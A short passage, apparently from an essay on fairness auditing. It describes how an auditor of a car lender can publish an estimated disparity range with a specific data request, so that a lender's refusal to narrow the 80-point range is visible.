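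There is still a real danger that a company will commission a weak estimate and present it as a full audit. An auditor can make this harder by publishing the estimated range alongside a request for the data that would narrow it. For the car lender, that request could be for a survey by an independent firm, followed by a count of approvals and refusals in each group. The request should specify at least several hundred respondents per group, the response rates among approved and refused applicants, and the privacy budget if the firm adds noise. If the lender refuses, readers can see that a fairly modest step would have greatly narrowed the 80-point range.
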